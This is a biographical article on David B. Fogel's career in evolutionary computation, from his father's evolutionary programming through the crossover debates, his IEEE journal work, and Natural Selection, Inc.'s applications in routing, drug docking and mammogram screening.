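# David B. Fogel: his career in evolutionary computation and Natural Selection, Inc.

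## His father's evolutionary programming and his own training, 1960–1992

David B. Fogel (born 1964) is an American engineer who works in evolutionary computation, a way of solving problems by repeatedly making random changes to candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. He co-founded Natural Selection, Inc. with his father in 1993 and is best known for Blondie24, a program that taught itself to play checkers.

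### Lawrence Fogel's proposal

David built his career on a method that his father, Lawrence J. Fogel (1928–2007), invented. Lawrence was an electrical engineer who had worked on cockpit instruments and held some of the earliest patents on noise cancellation. In 1960 he took leave from General Dynamics, whose Convair division built aircraft and missiles in San Diego, and went to the National Science Foundation in Washington. He was special assistant there to Richard Bolt, the associate director of research, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*. David recalled in an interview, Flyover Labs' *E71* (2016), that part of the job was to report to Congress on what research to fund, and that artificial intelligence was one of the subjects Lawrence looked into.

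Most researchers in the field were then trying either to model the brain or to program computers with the rules people use, an approach later called expert systems. Lawrence thought neither would work. He considered the brain too complicated, and in 1960 too poorly understood, to copy. Of the rule-based programs, he said four decades later in the San Diego Reader's *La Jollan David Fogel invented Blondie* that "They're only solving problems that are already solved." He defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems in new ways, so a program that holds only what its programmers know doesn't meet his definition, however well it performs.

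So he proposed to simulate evolution, which has run for some 3.5 billion years, instead of copying human intelligence, which is only one of its products. His director of research at the foundation told him this was a terrible idea because there were too many possible programs for anyone ever to search them all.

The premise is true, and it would be fatal if the method sampled programs blindly. What it does instead fits in one line, in the notation of *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011), a chapter that reprints a survey David wrote in 1994:

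x[t + 1] = s(v(x[t]))

Here x[t] is the population of candidate solutions at generation t, v is random variation and s is selection. Each generation starts from the survivors of the last, so the search stays near solutions that already work and tests only a tiny share of the rest. This helps only if a small change to a solution usually makes a small change in what it does. Much of David's early work was about how to meet that condition.

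Lawrence called his version evolutionary programming. It varies solutions by mutation, a random change to a single parent, and traditionally does not use crossover, which combines parts of two parents. He went back to General Dynamics in 1961 and worked on the idea there with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh. (He told the Reader that he joined Convair in 1962, after leaving the foundation. According to the society's biography and the IEEE obituary, he was already on leave from the company in 1960, which is more likely right.) The work became his 1964 doctoral dissertation at UCLA and then a 1966 book with Owens and Walsh, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*. In the IEEE obituary, *In Memoriam*, Piuri counts these as the first dissertation and the first book in evolutionary computation.

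Lawrence won a Navy contract for the research, and by David's account Convair told him to take the contract and start his own firm or get back to work. In 1965 he, Owens and Walsh founded Decision Science, Inc. in San Diego. Its first computers ran at perhaps half the speed of an Apple II, a home computer of the late 1970s. The firm's products included the Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, which ETHW's *Lawrence J. Fogel* describes as a heuristic approach to missile evasion in simulated air combat. George Burgin, a colleague from those years, also recalled work on time series and on system identification, which means inferring how an unknown device works from its inputs and outputs. The defense contractor Titan Systems acquired the firm in 1982.

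### The original algorithm

The test problem was to predict the next symbol in a sequence received one symbol at a time. The candidate solutions were finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and is always in one of them. When it reads a symbol, it emits a symbol, here its prediction, and moves to a next state. Both the prediction and the next state depend only on the current state and the symbol just read.

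Here is a constructed example, too small to be one of Fogel's own. Take the repeating sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. A machine with one state that always predicts 1 gets four of every six predictions right, since it misses each 0. The following two-state machine, starting in state A, gets all six:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | predicts 1, moves to B | predicts 0, stays in A |
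| B | (never happens) | predicts 1, returns to A |

The second state lets the machine tell the two 1s apart. Another 1 follows the first, and a 0 follows the second, but a machine with a single state cannot track which 1 it has just read.

Evolutionary programming has to find such a machine without anyone designing it. Fogel, Owens and Walsh (1965), in *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution*, described the simplest version, in which one parent competes with one offspring and the higher score wins. With a population, the procedure runs like this:

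1. Run every machine over the symbols seen so far and compare each output with the symbol that actually came next. A payoff function turns the hits and misses into a fitness score.
2. Copy each machine and mutate the copy in one of five ways: add a state, delete a state, change the initial state, change an output symbol, or change a next-state transition.
3. Score the offspring in the same way as their parents.
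4. Keep the better half of parents and offspring together as the new parents.
5. After a few rounds, let the best machine predict a symbol nobody has seen yet. Add the true symbol to the history and go back to the start.

The experiments of the 1960s used very small populations of three parents and three offspring, and ran five rounds between new symbols. The user chooses the payoff function, which can penalize one kind of mistake more than another or include a small penalty for every state to keep machines from growing without limit.

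In the constructed example, three mutations lead from the one-state machine to the perfect one. The first adds state B, which no transition leads to yet. The second redirects A's move on reading 0 to B. The third changes A's output on reading 1 from 1 to 0. This assumes that B is added with the right entries in its row, which in practice might take further mutations. The first two changes leave the score at four out of six, so if an offspring has to beat its parent to survive, selection discards them, and all three mutations have to occur at once. If a tie is enough, the changes can accumulate.

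### Education and defense work

David remembers first hearing about this work from his father at an airport in early 1981, after a visit to the Air Force Academy, but his parents told the Reader that he had already heard about it a thousand times in the car.

He was valedictorian of his high school class in La Jolla that year, decided against the academy, and went to UC San Diego, where he did badly. He got straight C's in his first quarter and, over two years, a few B's, one A and a couple of D's. He then transferred to UC Santa Barbara, where a statistics course for psychology students caught his interest, partly because he had played a lot of poker and already thought in odds. He earned all 180 available points in the course. He went on to take about thirteen more courses in probability and statistics, and graduated in 1985 with a degree in mathematical sciences.

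By then he was working for his father at Titan. He drove down from Santa Barbara on Thursdays, worked on Fridays and drove back on Sundays, then went full time after graduating. A biography at the bookseller Hugendubel lists him as a systems analyst at Titan from 1984 to 1988 and a senior principal engineer at ORINCON Corporation, another San Diego company, from 1988 to 1993. Lawrence moved to ORINCON too. While working there, David went back to school, somewhat nervously, at UC San Diego, where he earned a master's degree (1990) and a doctorate (1992) in engineering sciences. His adviser, Anthony Sebald, let him write his dissertation on evolutionary programming, which David said "certainly wasn't what everybody else was doing."

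The biographies list David's employers and job titles for his defense work in these years but don't name the systems he worked on. He has said only that Titan was the first place to pay him for evolutionary computation and that he continued it at ORINCON. Lawrence said that most of his own work at Titan had nothing to do with simulated evolution, and he credited David with reviving his interest in it.

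The most informative document is *Artificial Intelligence Through Evolutionary Programming* (Fogel and Fogel, 1986), a report the two wrote at Titan for the US Army Research Institute. According to its foreword, commanders need to forecast how an enemy will respond, but classical forecasting methods assume linear systems and minimize squared error, which is rarely what a commander cares about. The experiments are abstract and involve no actual enemy. They use short repeating strings of symbols, with and without noise, and a routing puzzle.

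Several of the results help show how well the father's algorithm worked. The standard test was the repeating string 101110011101. Letting offspring survive on a tie and machines grow to fifty states produced a perfect predictor, but no sooner than before. A penalty of 0.01 per state helped a little, and one of nine such runs produced a perfect eight-state machine by the 63rd prediction. That run scored 12,603 offspring in all. The table of an eight-state machine with two symbols has 16 entries with 16 possible values each, which gives 16^16, or about 2 × 10^19, possible tables. Many of those are the same machine with its states renamed, and more than one machine solves the problem, but the small number of offspring scored is still a decent reply to the objection Lawrence had met in Washington.

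The mix of mutations mattered more. When the Fogels raised the chance of adding a state to 30 percent and set the chance of deleting one at 10 percent, five of ten runs found a perfect predictor, whereas none of thirty earlier runs had. Noisy sequences were much harder to predict. With each symbol flipped one time in six, no predictor could expect to be right more than about 83 percent of the time. The best of ten runs reached about 65 percent, and the worst did no better than a coin flip after 196 predictions. The machines grew quickly to the size limit because they were fitting the noise along with the pattern.

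The routing puzzle was the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns home. Here the Fogels dropped multi-state machines. A solution was a list of cities, and a mutation moved one city to another place in the list. They placed 24 cities around the edge of a rectangle, where the perimeter is obviously the best tour, and 116 of 128 runs found it, after about 5,300 trials on average. The other runs got stuck, at least for a time, on a local optimum, a tour that no single mutation improves. To help runs escape local optima, the program sometimes kept an offspring slightly worse than its parent, and it became stricter about this as the run went on.

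The method did less well on larger problems. No run found the best tour of 50 or 100 randomly placed cities. With 256 cities, 10,000 trials cut the length of the initial tour roughly in half, which the Fogels called encouraging. But a random tour of 256 cities scattered over a square is around eleven times as long as the best one, so if the search started from a random tour, the halved version was still five or six times as long as the best.

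### From machines to numbers

David had moved from evolving finite-state machines to evolving lists of cities, and he soon made a larger change, to sets of real numbers. Many engineering solutions take this form, including the settings of a controller and the weights of a neural network. Real numbers also make it easy to keep offspring close to their parents, because a program can change 3.70 to 3.72, whereas an output symbol can only switch between 0 and 1.

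In *Comparing Genetic Operators with Gaussian Mutations in Simulated Evolutionary Processes*, Fogel and Atmar (1990) used this representation to solve systems of ten linear equations in ten unknowns. Each candidate was a vector of ten numbers, and its error was the total amount by which it missed the ten right-hand sides. Mutation changed each number by a random amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation one, so most offspring were close to their parent and a few were far away.

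Selection was less strict than in the original algorithm. Each vector competed against ten others, and its chance of winning each contest was its opponent's error divided by the sum of the two errors. A vector with error 8 would beat one with error 10 with probability 10/18, or about 0.56. The vectors with the most wins became the next parents, so a slightly worse candidate often survived. The paper compared Gaussian mutation with crossover, and its conclusion in favor of mutation was part of a long dispute with advocates of genetic algorithms.

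The drawback of a fixed standard deviation is that the steps don't shrink as the search nears the answer. The starting vectors in that experiment were spread out with a standard deviation of 30, so steps of size 1 were small at first. Once a vector is within a hundredth of the answer in every coordinate, the same steps nearly always overshoot. One could shrink the steps on a schedule, but someone would have to guess the schedule, and the right step size may differ between coordinates.

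Self-adaptation leaves the choice to evolution. In *Meta-Evolutionary Programming* (1991), David, his father and J. W. Atmar gave each candidate two lists: the solution itself, x₁ to xₙ, and a standard deviation for each component, σ₁ to σₙ. An offspring inherits both lists with changes. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel, in *An Evolutionary Programming Approach to Self-Adaptation on Finite State Machines*, restate the rules:

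xᵢ′ = xᵢ + N(0, σᵢ)

σᵢ′ = σᵢ + α · σᵢ · N(0, 1)

N(0, σᵢ) is a Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ, and α is a constant that controls how fast the step sizes change. If a σᵢ becomes zero or negative, the program resets it to a small positive number ε. Selection affects the σ values only indirectly, because a candidate whose step sizes suit its surroundings tends to have better offspring, which inherit similar step sizes.

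The German engineer Hans-Paul Schwefel had already published a similar scheme, which the Fogels arrived at independently. His version multiplies instead of adding:

σᵢ′ = σᵢ · exp(τ · N(0, 1) + τ′ · Nᵢ(0, 1))

The first draw is shared by all components, the second is made anew for each one, and τ and τ′ are constants. An exponential is never negative, so no reset is necessary. Under Schwefel's rule, a step size is as likely to double as to halve, and the two changes cancel out. Under the 1991 rule, a 50 percent rise is as likely as a 50 percent fall, but the two together leave 75 percent of the original, so step sizes tend to shrink without selection. David later compared the rules with N. Saravanan and found that Schwefel's generally did better, at least when each component varies independently. It is unclear whether this shrinkage is the reason. Sebald, his adviser, suggested also allowing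 correlated changes in different components, so that a search can move diagonally along a valley. David and his colleagues added this extension in 1992.

Fogel and colleagues also applied the idea to his father's finite-state machines. They gave each part of a machine a number governing how often mutation would change that part, and let those numbers evolve too, so that useful parts could gradually stop changing. In 50 runs on each of two repeating strings, with 100 machines over 750 generations, the self-adapting versions did at least as well as the version without self-adaptation and often seemed to improve faster. The researchers cautioned that the significance tests were not conclusive, because the comparisons at successive generations were not independent.

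### Tic-tac-toe

For his dissertation, David also evolved neural networks to play tic-tac-toe, and he published the experiment in 1993. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected functions whose adjustable weights determine the output for a given input. *Reimplementing Fogel's Tic-Tac-Toe Paper* (Skycak, 2022) describes the design in enough detail to rebuild it.

Each network received nine numbers, one for each square: 1 for its own mark, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. It output nine numbers, and the program played the empty square with the highest value, which ruled out illegal moves. Each network had a hidden layer of one to ten nodes. The run began with fifty networks that had random weights. Each produced one offspring by adding a Gaussian draw with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05 to every weight and, half the time, trying to add or delete a hidden node.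 Evolution thus determined each network's size as well as its weights.

Every network played 32 games per generation, always moving first, against an opponent that followed written rules. The opponent moved at random one time in ten. Otherwise, it won if it could, blocked a win if it had to, or else looked for a line with one mark and two open squares. It had no rule about forks, which are positions with two threats at once, so a network could beat it even when it made no random moves.

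A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Under this scoring, a network that draws all 32 games outscores one that wins 29 and loses 3, so avoiding losses mattered more than winning. The program then compared each network's total with those of ten others picked at random and kept the fifty networks that came out ahead most often.

David ran this twenty times, for 800 generations each, and the average score of the best network rose. Skycak advises anyone repeating the experiment to expect a final network that beats a random player the vast majority of the time. The Reader describes the original as "merely" proficient, which seems fair because most children learn how to force a draw in this game.

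The networks had to learn tic-tac-toe without being told about blocking, forks or openings, as Lawrence had asked in 1960. But their opponent followed rules for decent play that someone had to write, and the networks could learn to avoid only the mistakes that opponent could exploit. When David took up checkers a few years later, he had the networks play one another instead.

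## The society, journal, books and IEEE offices, from 1991

### One name for separate schools

Evolutionary programming was one of three schools that had grown up separately. John Holland had developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan. These usually encode each solution as a string of bits and make new strings mainly by crossover. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel had developed evolution strategies in Berlin, initially as a way to tune engineering designs by experiment, and at first relied on mutation alone. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, noted with some surprise that researchers in these schools stayed isolated from one another until a few meetings in the early 1990s. This isolation helps explain how the Fogels could reinvent self-adaptation a decade after Schwefel.

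David Fogel founded the Evolutionary Programming Society in 1991. He chaired its first conference, at a La Jolla hotel in February 1992, and the second a year later. The second also drew people from the other schools of evolutionary computation. Schwefel and two German colleagues compared evolution strategies with evolutionary programming, and Qi and Palmieri presented a paper on mutation in genetic algorithms.

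Evolution strategies and evolutionary programming, the two mutation-based schools, differed very little. In the 1994 survey in *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*, David counted two essential differences. Evolution strategies always kept the best solutions, while evolutionary programming usually chose survivors through a tournament that involved some chance. Evolution strategies also treated each solution as an individual, which can mate, while evolutionary programming treated it as a whole species, which can't mate with another.

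David also dates the name "evolutionary computation" to 1991, without crediting it to anyone. In 1993 MIT Press launched a journal with that title under Kenneth De Jong, a former student of Holland's, and its first issue included papers by both Schwefel and David. The two camps also wrote together, as when Spears, De Jong, David and others coauthored *An Overview of Evolutionary Computation*. David was clearly one of the main organizers of the merger, but people in every school were working toward it.

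The Evolutionary Programming Conference ran every year through 1998. It then merged with the IEEE's own conference on evolutionary computation and a British series on genetic algorithms in engineering to form the Congress on Evolutionary Computation, first held in 1999. At about the same time, Whitley announced in *Editorial Introduction* that the genetic-algorithm researchers' conference had merged with the one on genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, to form the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference. Both new conferences took the name "evolutionary computation", and they are still the field's two main conferences.

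### Holland's case for crossover

The schools also disagreed about how evolution works as a search method. Holland held that crossover is the main search operator in a genetic algorithm and that mutation is a background operator that keeps any bit value from disappearing for good.

Suppose the task is to get as many 1s as possible in a string of six bits, and the parents are 111000 and 000111. One-point crossover cuts both strings at the same random place and swaps the ends. A cut in the middle produces 111111, the best possible string, and 000000, the worst. Selection keeps the first and discards the second. Mutation alone would have to flip three specific bits by chance to produce 111111 from either parent.

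Holland's general argument uses schemata, which are patterns with some positions fixed and the rest free. For example, the schema 01## covers 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111. A string of L bits belongs to 2^L schemata, so scoring one string gives a little information about all of them. Holland called this implicit parallelism. He recommended binary strings because a two-symbol alphabet maximizes the number of schemata each trial samples.

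His schema theorem puts a lower bound on how many copies of a schema H to expect in the next generation:

E[m(H, t + 1)] ≥ m(H, t) · (f(H) / f̄) · [1 − p_c · δ(H)/(L − 1) − p_m · o(H)]

Here m(H, t) is the number of strings that match H now, f(H) is their average fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. The bracket subtracts the chance that variation breaks the pattern. p_c is the crossover rate, p_m is the mutation rate per bit, o(H) is the number of fixed positions, and δ(H) is the distance between the first and last of them.

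With 21-bit strings, a crossover rate of 0.8 and a mutation rate of 0.001, the expected number of copies of a schema with three fixed positions and fitness 20 percent above average grows by at least 10 percent per generation if those positions span a distance of 2. If they span 15, the theorem guarantees only that about 48 percent of the copies remain. Short, fit patterns should therefore spread, and Holland and others proposed that crossover then assembles these "building blocks" into larger ones. The theorem doesn't establish this last step, because it covers only the survival of existing patterns over one generation and accounts for crossover only as a process that disrupts them.

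### David's experiments and objections

David's first test was the 1990 experiment with J. W. Atmar on systems of ten linear equations. Crossover and inversion, which reverses a segment of a solution, both compared poorly with simple Gaussian mutation. A single equation, x + y = 10, shows why crossover has trouble here. The parents (9, 1) and (2, 8) both solve it, but if they swap their second numbers, the offspring are (9, 8) and (2, 1), and each misses by 7. How well one number works depends on the other, which geneticists call epistasis.

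The experiment was not a neutral test, because the error in a linear system has no local optima, so a search that takes small random steps can always make progress. Crossover also has little to gain from combining partial solutions when all the good solutions lie in one place. In *On the Effectiveness of Crossover in Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994), Fogel and Stayton extended the comparison to a set of mathematical functions and again found no general advantage for crossover. This is better evidence, but the result still depends on which functions they chose and how well they tuned each algorithm.

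The experiment I find most awkward for the building-block idea came from within the genetic-algorithm school.

Gilbert Syswerda compared one-point crossover with uniform crossover, which takes each bit from either parent at random and so breaks up building blocks as thoroughly as possible. Uniform crossover generally found better solutions with less computation. If crossover worked by preserving building blocks, the uniform version should have done worse. David cited this result in his 1994 survey, where he concluded that the relevance of building blocks was unclear and probably varied widely between problems.

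He also attacked the theory behind binary strings. In 1997 he and Adam Ghozeil showed that no alphabet has a built-in advantage. If each bit string corresponds to exactly one whole number, any operation on bit strings has an equivalent on the numbers, which converts the number to bits, applies the operation, and converts the result back. The two searches then match step for step, however many schemata each alphabet has. This undercuts the argument for binary strings, but it equally rules out any built-in advantage for David's real numbers, since performance depends on how well the operation suits the problem.

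They also showed that when fitness is noisy, selection can favor the schema with the lower average score. Suppose a solution with schema A always scores 1, and a solution with schema B scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. B has the higher average, 1.5. But if the population holds one of each and they reproduce in proportion to their scores, B's expected share of the offspring is the average of 0 and 3/4, or 0.375, down from one half. The effect shrinks when each schema has many copies whose scores vary independently, so it is a problem mainly for small populations.

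By 1998 David did not reject crossover entirely, but thought it worked best where the parts of a solution contribute independently. He based this view on later results and on a 1967 study by Reed, Toombs and Barricelli, which had already used self-adaptation and tested the value of recombination.

### When crossover helps

Theorists have since proved that crossover can also help a great deal where the parts do interact. The standard example is a function called Jump. Fitness rises with the number of 1s in a string of n bits until only k zeros remain, then drops sharply, and recovers only at the string of all 1s. A population easily reaches the edge of this drop, but mutation must then flip all k remaining zeros at once without changing any other bit. With n = 100, k = 4 and the usual mutation rate of 1/n, the chance is about one in 260 million per attempt.

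If two parents at the edge each have four zeros, all in different places, they differ in eight positions, and at each of these one parent has a 1. Uniform crossover picks the 1 at all eight with probability 1/2^8, or one in 256, regardless of the string's length.

Jansen and Wegener proved around 2000 that a genetic algorithm can exploit this, but their proof assumed an unrealistically low crossover rate. Opris, Lengler and Sudholt (2024) removed most of that restriction for a variant that tries crossover several times on the same pair of parents. For any fixed k and a large enough population, the variant's expected running time grows no faster than n² log n, whereas mutation alone takes on the order of n^k. Crossover also helps on easy problems. Sudholt proved in 2017 that a simple genetic algorithm maximizes the number of 1s about twice as fast as the best algorithm that uses only standard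 mutation.

All of this depends on the parents being different. If every string at the edge has its zeros in the same places, crossover only reproduces the parents, which is the premature convergence David had warned about in 1994. Much of the recent work consists of proofs that a population stays diverse enough. David was right that crossover has no general superiority, but if he meant that it helps only when the parts are independent, he was wrong.

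For problems whose variables are real numbers, practice has ended up closer to his side. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Parameter Optimization* (Bäck, Kononova and colleagues, 2023) describes CMA-ES as the state of the art among evolution strategies. CMA-ES draws each generation from a Gaussian distribution and learns the shape of that distribution from steps that worked. It still combines parents, but it takes a weighted average of the best ones instead of splicing them. It also drops the kind of self-adaptation the Fogels used, partly because a candidate with good step sizes can still have an unlucky mutation and be eliminated, and its step sizes are then lost.

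### The IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation

In 1996 the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, made David the founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, a new journal for the whole field. The first issue came out in April 1997 and opened with his two-page editorial, *Evolutionary Computation* (Fogel, 1997), whose index terms include genetic mutations, pharmaceutical technology and power systems. Papers in dblp's listing of Volume 1 describe a path planner for mobile robots, a genetic algorithm for routing wires on chips, neural networks that combine financial forecasts, and Dorigo and Gambardella's ant colony system, which finds short tours by imitating the trails ants leave.

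The journal published work on genetic algorithms despite David's views on crossover. In 2002, his last year as editor, it published NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several conflicting goals, which became one of the most cited methods in the field. Fogel (2002) announced the handover in *Transition to a New Editor-in-Chief*, in the final issue of that year. Xin Yao took over in 2003, and Wikipedia's *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* lists Garrison Greenwood and Kay Chen Tan after him.

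The journal's impact factor, roughly the number of citations a recent article receives in a year, was 8.5 in 2018, which is high for computer science. IEEE says the journal has been the field's primary archival venue since its founding. It now covers any method in which selection and variation act on a population.

### No free lunch

The first issue also contained the paper that has probably caused the most argument about what evolutionary computation can do, David Wolpert and William Macready's "No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization." They proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. In symbols, for algorithms a₁ and a₂ that never test the same point twice,

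Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the sequence of scores an algorithm has seen after m tests, and the sum runs over every possible function f from points to scores.

The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, and two scores, 0 and 1. There are four possible functions. Suppose the goal is to find a 1, and compare an algorithm that tests A first with one that tests B first:

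| Function | Score of A | Score of B | Tests needed, A first | Tests needed, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no 1 exists | no 1 exists |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm succeeds on its first test for two of the four functions, and each needs four tests in total for the three functions that contain a 1. The first score carries no information about the second, so a cleverer algorithm would do no better. If A scores 0, functions 1 and 2 remain, and B is as likely to be 0 as 1. The same holds for any finite number of points. When every function counts equally, an algorithm can't learn anything about the untested points from the tested ones, so hill climbing does no better than hill descending.

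The theorem gave David an argument against the claim that genetic algorithms were the best general-purpose optimizer. It applies equally to evolutionary programming, and so counts against any hope that simulated evolution is a good way to solve problems of every kind. Evolutionary algorithms even do slightly worse than the theorem's average, because they often retest points they have already visited.

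Evolution could still do better than blind search on the problems people actually have without contradicting the theorem. Nearly all of the functions the theorem sums over are random noise, in which neighboring solutions have unrelated scores. Most engineering problems are smoother than that, and mutation exploits the smoothness. The theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are, so one has to find out by testing the method on real problems.

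The result also has an exception that matters for David's later work. Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that it can fail for coevolution, in which candidates compete against one another to produce a champion. Some ways of choosing a champion are better than others even when averaged over all possible games.

### Books

*Evolutionary Computation: Toward a New Philosophy of Machine Intelligence* (1995, with new editions in 2000 and 2006) is David's fullest statement of his father's case for evolving machine intelligence. The book supports that case with history, convergence theory and experiments.

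One of the experiments uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. David evolved finite-state machines that read the previous pair of moves and output the next one. In one version, 50 parents played long matches against every other machine in the population. The machines started out random, with one to five states, and could grow to eight. The population soon settled into mutual cooperation, although defecting scores more in any single round. A typical evolved machine cooperated after cooperation and defected after mutual defection, so a purely selfish opponent could not take advantage of it for long. Unlike in his tic-tac-toe work, David did not have to supply a good strategy for the machines to play against.

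Fogel edited the *Handbook of Evolutionary Computation* (1997) with Thomas Bäck and Zbigniew Michalewicz. It collects the methods of all the schools of evolutionary computation. Bäck and colleagues recalled in 2023 that the editors took it on because there was still some hope of covering the whole field from a unified point of view.

*Evolutionary Computation: The Fossil Record* (1998) reprints early papers with David's introductions. The papers suggest that the field had more than three founders. Alex Fraser in Australia and Hans Bremermann in the United States, among others, simulated evolution in the 1950s and early 1960s with methods much like Holland's. David concluded that people had independently invented the same ideas many times, and he expected the differences between the schools to become "of only historical interest."

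*How to Solve It: Modern Heuristics* (2000), a textbook by Michalewicz and Fogel, takes its title from George Pólya's 1945 guide to mathematical problem solving. It covers classical optimization, evolutionary algorithms and other search methods, with puzzles between the chapters. Its central advice is to think about the problem before choosing a method. An exact solution to a simplified model may be less useful than an approximate solution to an accurate one. Evolutionary algorithms have an advantage in such cases because they need only a way to score candidates. The advice fits well with the no free lunch theorem, since the user has to supply the knowledge that no algorithm has by default.

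### Offices and awards

David became editor-in-chief of the journal *BioSystems* in 2000, after the death of Michael Conrad, who had worked on evolutionary learning since the 1970s. He and three colleagues wrote the memorial tribute to Conrad that opens the fifth volume of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*, according to researchr. He was general chairman of the 2002 World Congress on Computational Intelligence, which brings together the IEEE conferences on neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary computation.

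IEEE (2006) lists him as vice president for members' activities of its Computational Intelligence Society. He founded its symposium series in 2007 and was president of the society in 2008 and 2009.

In 2004 he received the IEEE's Kiyo Tomiyasu Award, a prize for early to mid-career work on technologies with promising applications. In 2008 the Computational Intelligence Society gave him its Evolutionary Computation Pioneer Award, and the University of Pretoria gave him an honorary doctorate. He also won a pioneer award from the optics society SPIE in 2003 and Spain's CajAstur Prize for soft computing in 2012.

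Fogel probably became an IEEE Fellow, the organization's highest grade of membership, in 1999. Some accounts say 2008, but that can't be right. ETHW's *David B. Fogel* already describes him as a Fellow while giving his current post as vice president of publications for the IEEE Neural Networks Society, a name the society dropped several years before 2008. His papers on checkers from around 2000 also list him as a Fellow, which fits the 1999 date.

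## Natural Selection, Inc. and his other companies, from 1993

David and Lawrence Fogel founded Natural Selection, Inc. in La Jolla in 1993, the year after David finished his doctorate, and were at first its only employees. By about the end of 2001, when the San Diego Reader interviewed the family, the company had a staff of 13. Lawrence ran the military work. David's younger brother Gary, who had joined in 1998 with a doctorate in biology from UCLA, worked on biological problems. Their mother Eva, a former nurse whose official title was "owner," handled payroll and human resources.

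David was executive vice president and chief scientist in 2000. A later author's note at Hugendubel lists him as chief executive, but by 2016 Gary had that job and David was president.

### How the company works

*Quantitative structure–activity relationships by evolved neural networks* (Landavazo, Fogel and Fogel, 2002) describes the company's general method. The first step is to write the goal as an objective function, which gives every possible solution a score. The next is to choose a representation, a kind of mutation and a selection rule that suit the problem. Then the program evolves solutions until one is good enough to use.

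Fogel (2000) points out in *What is evolutionary computation?* that linear programming needs a score that is a weighted sum, and gradient methods need one that changes smoothly. An evolutionary algorithm has neither restriction, so it can take points off a delivery route for reaching a certain customer before noon, even though this makes the score jump at noon. If a truck breaks down, the program can also continue from its current population instead of starting again.

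David told Flyover Labs in 2016 that he first asks whether a problem needs evolution. If the problem is linear, a standard statistical package will solve it, and evolution wastes computing time.

Some of the commercial work was similar to the traveling salesman problem. Lawrence said that the company had helped Greyhound with its bus routes and helped Levi Strauss decide which garments should go through which machines in what order. He gave no results for either job. Gary ran a demonstration for the Reader with 100 randomly placed cities. After 10,000 generations, which took under a minute, the best tour had a length of 772.5. After 15,000 generations it was 767, about 2.4 percent longer than 749, the shortest length Gary believed possible.

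That is far better than the Fogels had managed on large problems in 1986. Some of the improvement came from faster computers, and some may have come from a better mutation. In the version David published in 2000, a mutation reverses a stretch of the tour, which replaces only two links between cities. The 1986 mutation moved one city to another place in the tour, which usually replaced three.

### Fitting a drug to HIV-1 protease

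One of the company's first projects was for Agouron Pharmaceuticals. HIV needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to reproduce, and a molecule, or ligand, that fills the enzyme's binding site can block it. Predicting how a ligand will sit in the site, known as docking, is difficult because most drug molecules are flexible. A ligand with ten rotatable bonds, each tried in steps of 10 degrees, has 36^10, or nearly 4 × 10^15, possible shapes. A full search must also cover the ligand's position and orientation.

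Daniel Gehlhaar and colleagues, including both David and Lawrence, published their solution in the journal *Chemistry & Biology* in 1995. David described it for engineers in his 2000 article:

- Each candidate was one conformation of the ligand, meaning one set of rotation angles for its bonds. The population held more than 1,000 of them.
- Mutation changed the angles at random.
- The score estimated how energetically favorable the fit was. It took account of how well the ligand's shape matched the surface of the site, the electrical attraction and repulsion between atoms, and the van der Waals forces that keep two atoms from occupying the same place.
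- After the last generation, a gradient method adjusted each angle to the nearest energy minimum.

The test ligand was AG-1343, a candidate AIDS drug. The best 150 candidates in the second generation had many different shapes, but by generation 149 the population had largely converged on one. If each generation included about a thousand new conformations, the whole run scored around 150,000. The final prediction differed very little from the structure crystallographers had determined by experiment.

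This was a real test, because the crystal structure didn't depend on the program's own scoring. But Fogel shows a single successful run and doesn't give the share of runs that failed. He also says that the method can pick out the most promising drugs from many candidates. That is harder than docking one molecule, because the scores have to be comparable between molecules, and a good match for AG-1343 doesn't show that they are.

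AG-1343 became nelfinavir, which Agouron sold as Viracept. The molecule and its crystal structure already existed before the docking experiment, which used them as a test. Gary told the Reader that the company had also found new leads for Agouron much faster than chemists could by trying one molecule at a time. David said in 2016 that Pfizer, which by then owned Agouron, still used the software. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on the brothers' word.

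### Screening mammogram features

Eva was diagnosed with breast cancer in January 1995, and David said this was the main reason the company took up the subject. The company won a $70,000 research contract the same year. He thought a program would be most useful if it reliably recognized benign cases, so that radiologists had more time for the suspicious ones.

In *Evolving artificial neural networks for screening features from mammograms*, Fogel, Wasson and colleagues (1998) used 216 cases suspicious enough to have needed a surgical biopsy, which found 111 malignant and 105 benign. Eugene Wasson, the project's medical expert, examined the mammograms and recorded up to 12 features of each case as numbers. The networks received these numbers and the patient's age, and their output indicated whether a malignancy was present.

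Evolutionary programming set the weights. In work of this kind, the company usually scored a network by the average squared difference between its output and the right answer, though Landavazo and colleagues note that any payoff can be used, including one that penalizes a missed cancer more than a false alarm. The researchers used cross-validation, testing each network on cases that were not used to train it.

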